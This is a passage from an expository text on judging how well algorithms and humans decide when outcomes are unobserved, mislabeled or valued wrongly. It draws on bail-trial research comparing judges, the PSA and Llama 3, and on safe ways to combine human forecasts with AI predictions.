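### Outcomes that nobody sees

Evaluators face *selective labels* when they observe an outcome only if the decision-maker chose a particular action. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) give bail, credit and medical follow-up as examples and warn that accuracy calculated from the observed outcomes may misrepresent how well an algorithm performs.

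Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 600 of them, of whom 120 commit a new crime, and holds the other 400. An algorithm that uses only these records would release all 1,000. That decision is correct for 80% of the 600 whose outcomes are known. If half of the 400 would also have committed a crime, it is correct for 68% of all 1,000. The data don't show what those 400 people would have done, so the algorithm's true accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 88%.

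To report 80% for the whole group, an evaluator has to assume that outcomes are *missing at random*, which means that the people the judge detained would, if released, have behaved the same way on average as released people with the same records. This assumption fails if the judge acted on useful private information, such as signs of danger noticed in court, and using such information is a main reason for having a judge.

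The judge's score is just as uncertain. If r of the 400 would have committed a crime, the judge decides 480 + r cases correctly and the algorithm 880 − r. Each score could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, but as r rises, the judge's score rises and the algorithm's falls. The judge does better whenever r is above 200, so an evaluator can compare the two without knowing either score exactly.

If both kinds of mistake count equally, the fair coin is the only reference point that doesn't depend on the missing outcomes. The feasible optimum changes with them, because a rational agent would need to know how dangerous the 400 were.

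### Comparing judges with and without a recommendation

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) developed a method for comparing people alone, people with an algorithm and the algorithm alone when outcomes are missing in this way. They applied it to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

Soon after an arrest there, a judge either releases the person on a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit, or demands *cash bail*. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the cases.

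The team judged each decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond. A *false negative* is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. A *false positive* is cash bail for someone who would have committed none. With the loss from a false negative set at 1 and the loss from a false positive at ℓ,

average loss = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives

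The researchers can see the false negatives but never the false positives. Random assignment still lets them estimate the difference in false positives between the two groups, because people who would commit no crime on a signature bond make up the same share of both, apart from chance. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is a correct release that the researchers can see, or cash bail, which is a false positive. So if the share of correct releases is lower in one group, its share of false positives must be higher by the same amount, again apart from chance.

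Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 550 | 540 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

The recommendation prevents ten false negatives but turns ten correct releases into false positives, although nobody knows how many false positives there were to begin with. Overall, it makes no difference if both mistakes count equally, and it makes decisions worse if a false positive is twice as bad.

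The method assumes that whether the judge sees the recommendation is random, at least among cases with the same recorded features, and that in every kind of case the judge has some chance of seeing it and some chance of not seeing it. It also assumes that the recommendation affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision. This would be false if, for example, a judge read the recommendation aloud and frightened the person into behaving. Recommendations in earlier cases must not influence later decisions, and the team used only first arrests to make this more plausible. The method assumes nothing about how the judge decides or what the judge knows.

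The algorithm alone is harder to evaluate because no group of people received its decisions. The researchers can still calculate what it would have recommended in every case. When the judge and the algorithm agree, they make the same mistakes, so only disagreements affect the comparison. If the algorithm recommends cash bail and the judge chooses a signature bond, the researchers can tell from the outcome which was right. In the opposite case, they can't observe what the defendant would have done with a signature bond.

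Suppose that in 1,000 cases the judge releases 80 people for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, and 60 of them commit no new crime. The algorithm would have been wrong about those 60 and the judge was wrong about the other 20, so the algorithm would have made 40 more mistakes. In another 20 cases, the judge imposes cash bail where the algorithm recommended release, and nobody knows whether those people would have committed a new crime if released. Depending on those outcomes, the gap could be anywhere from 20 to 60 mistakes, so the judge does better in every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive the narrowest range that the data allow, partly by using each half of the trial to fill in information missing from the other.

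### What the bail trial found

The analysis uses interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled in the trial. The main results concern new crimes, which occurred in 25% of cases.

| Comparison | What the method gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with PSA and judge alone | An estimate of the difference | No significant difference in either kind of mistake |
| PSA alone and judge alone | A range for the difference | PSA has more false positives; no clear difference in false negatives |
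| Llama 3 alone and judge alone | A range for the difference | Llama 3 has more false positives; no clear difference in false negatives |

The judge departed from the PSA in about 30% of cases and agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. The changed decisions were not measurably better. This is only weak evidence that the PSA makes no difference, because the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues calculate in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a sample of 2,000 cases would have only a 30% chance of detecting a five-point change in the loss.

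The trial's final results are similar. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that 28% of people committed a new crime when the judge had the PSA and 27% when the judge did not, a difference that chance could explain. They also found no significant change in missed court dates or days in jail.

The comparison between the PSA alone and the judge was informative because the PSA was usually harsher when they disagreed, and those are the disagreements whose outcomes the researchers could see. The data favour the judge when a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio the comparison is inconclusive, and the data do not favour the PSA alone at any value of ℓ from 0.01 to 100. The team's headline claim that the PSA alone is less accurate than the judge is therefore slightly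 too strong for the whole sample, because the evidence is inconclusive when both mistakes count equally. The claim does hold for non-white arrestees, about whom the PSA alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge.

The team also tested Llama 3, an older language model that had no part in the trial, by giving it the same facts the PSA uses. An advantage of the method is that evaluators can test any rule whose decisions can be calculated after the trial.

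One such rule is never to demand cash bail. In the supplement, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that this policy does better than the judge once a false positive is roughly twice as bad as a false negative. So a rule that uses no information about the case is better than the judge over nearly the whole range in which the trial shows the judge to be better than the PSA.

The supplement also shows how much the results can depend on the data. It analyses Pennsylvania sentencing records from judges who never saw the algorithm's predictions. When the judge and the algorithm disagreed, the algorithm was usually more lenient. In 27% of cases the judge imprisoned someone it predicted would not be rearrested, and the opposite happened in only 12%. Most disagreements were therefore of the hidden kind. There was also no second group to help fill the gaps, and every range included zero.

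### Using advice of unknown quality

Sometimes a person has no past outcomes to judge an algorithm by. A scientist can get a language model's predictions for a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but may need years to run enough of the experiments to learn how good the predictions are. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when such a person can safely use the advice.

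In the basic model, a person forecasts an unknown quantity θ and is penalized by the square of the error. The person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how the AI's predictions vary with them. The only thing the person does not know is how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. A safe rule must do at least as well as the person alone for every relationship between the AI's predictions and the truth that the person considers possible, and better for at least one.

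Such a rule exists if the AI's predictions have at least some known minimum of positive correlation with the truth and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If the errors do tend to go in the same direction, the minimum has to be higher. Let H be the best forecast from the person's own information and A the AI's prediction. The general condition that Byun and Wilder derive then simplifies to

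lowest plausible covariance of A with θ > covariance of A with H

The AI's predictions must follow the truth more closely than they follow the person's forecast. The person can measure how closely the predictions follow the forecast by comparing the two, without waiting for outcomes, but needs grounds for believing that the predictions follow the truth more closely.

The safe rule first removes from A whatever the person could have predicted from H, then adds a cautious share of the remainder to H. For example, let θ and A each have a variance of 1 and H a variance of 0.5. The person's average squared error using H alone is then 0.5. Suppose the covariance of A with H is 0.2, and the person is confident that the covariance of A with θ is at least 0.3. The safe rule then guarantees an error of 0.489 or less. If the covariance of A with θ is actually 0.5, the rule reduces the error to 0.446,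 while someone who knew the true covariance could reach 0.402. If the person could rule out only values below 0.15, no use of the AI would be safe, because the remainder might be negatively correlated with θ.

The safe rule is guaranteed to do better than the person alone. The AI alone might still do better than the two together, so the guarantee doesn't ensure complementarity, which requires beating both. The safe rule also usually falls short of the feasible optimum, because that optimum depends on the relationship the person doesn't know.

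Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96, and the safe rule did not measurably improve on the human forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, part of such a correlation may be automatic, because any two cautious forecasters are too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no. When the forecasts were of the results of 43 social science surveys, the correlation was 0.22, and the rule reduced squared error by about 3%.

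They then tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Asking it to reason as a contrarian made the correlation for the surveys negative (−0.34). The AI's squared error rose from 0.029 to 0.035, but the safe rule now reduced the human error by about 6%. As with the Complementary rule in the hiring game, the adviser that helped people more was less accurate on its own. None of the other instructions made the correlation negative.

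### Errors in the recorded truth

So far the recorded outcomes, where they exist, have been correct. Suppose instead that a clerk enters the wrong answer in 10% of cases at random. A person who decides correctly in a share *a* of cases will then appear to be right in a share 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a). In the hiring game, the reference points would move like this:

| | True score | Score with 10% of answers wrong |
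|---|---|---|
| Feasible optimum | 96% | 86.8% |
| Players with Complementary | 81.6% | 75.3% |
| Best algorithm alone | 76% | 70.8% |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% |

Every score moves a fifth of the way towards the coin, so the distances between the lines also shrink by a fifth. The share realised does not change, so players with Complementary still cover 28% of the range from the best algorithm to the optimum.

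This holds only if all mistakes are equally bad. In the parking lot example, salting is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 1/11, about 9%. If a faulty thermometer recorded the wrong state on 10% of nights, even the safest forecast would seem to carry a 10.5% chance of frost. That is above the threshold, so an evaluator using those records would conclude that a rational agent salts every night.

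Errors that favour one party are worse than random ones. Suppose that in a random fifth of cases the clerk records the best algorithm's decision as the right answer, as might happen if a hospital's final diagnosis relied on the program it was testing. In the hiring game, the algorithm's measured score would rise from 76% to 80.8%. The feasible optimum would fall from 96% to 91.2%, because a player who rightly departed from the algorithm would sometimes be marked wrong. People's apparent room to improve on the algorithm would shrink from 20 points to about 10, and the coin's score would not change.

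The record can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities* includes a chest X-ray test in which the state to predict was the result of two blood tests. The radiologists had written their reports to describe the X-rays, not to predict those results. The image models had an advantage because they were trained on the blood test results, but the reports still added information to every model.

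### Payoffs that leave something out

An evaluator who gets the payoff wrong can make a good decision-maker look careless. In the parking lot example, suppose the evaluator assumes that an icy lot costs 100, but the true cost is 300 because the caretaker also worries about elderly visitors. The caretaker then salts when the chance of frost is above about 3%, which happens in three of the four forecasts. The algorithm, built for the assumed cost, salts in only two.

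| Average payoff a night | If ice cost 100, as assumed | With the true cost of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible optimum | −5.69 | −7.18 |
| Algorithm alone | −5.69 | −8.39 |
| Caretaker | −6.87 | −7.18 |
| Fair coin | −8.58 | −16.54 |

The algorithm reaches the optimum under the assumed payoff and the caretaker falls short of it, but the reverse is true under the true payoff. The omission from the assumed payoff makes the caretaker look worse because only the caretaker is pursuing the true goal.

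One safeguard is to repeat the comparison with different payoffs, as Ben-Michael and colleagues do by varying ℓ. But varying the weights on the same two mistakes can't account for a consideration that neither mistake includes. Their measure counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if the person would also commit one after paying bail. They acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what the person would do in both situations.

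Danser and colleagues estimate that in Dane County the choice of bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people, although more than a quarter commit a new crime. If this is right, most of the cash bail decisions that count as correct prevented nothing, and neither the judge's score nor the PSA's is a good measure of how much crime was prevented. Danser and colleagues call this explanation their best guess.

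Evaluators can also mistakenly treat people with different payoffs as one decision-maker. Suppose a doctor who flags a share x of healthy patients also flags a share √x of sick ones, and that an algorithm faces the same trade-off. One doctor is more concerned to avoid false alarms, and flags 4% of healthy patients and 20% of sick ones. Another is more concerned to avoid missing sick patients, and flags 64% and 80%. On average they flag 34% of healthy patients and 50% of sick ones. If the algorithm also flagged 34% of healthy patients, it would flag 58% of sick ones, so it looks better than the doctors even though it is no better than either of them at telling the sick from the healthy.

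Feng and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt studies that compare an algorithm with the average doctor. In their data, doctors with at least 300 diagnoses flagged an average of 24% of their healthy cases, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across doctors. They therefore compared the algorithm with each doctor separately. This still assumes that each doctor applies the same threshold to every patient, so a doctor who uses a lower threshold for patients who live far from a hospital would look inconsistent.
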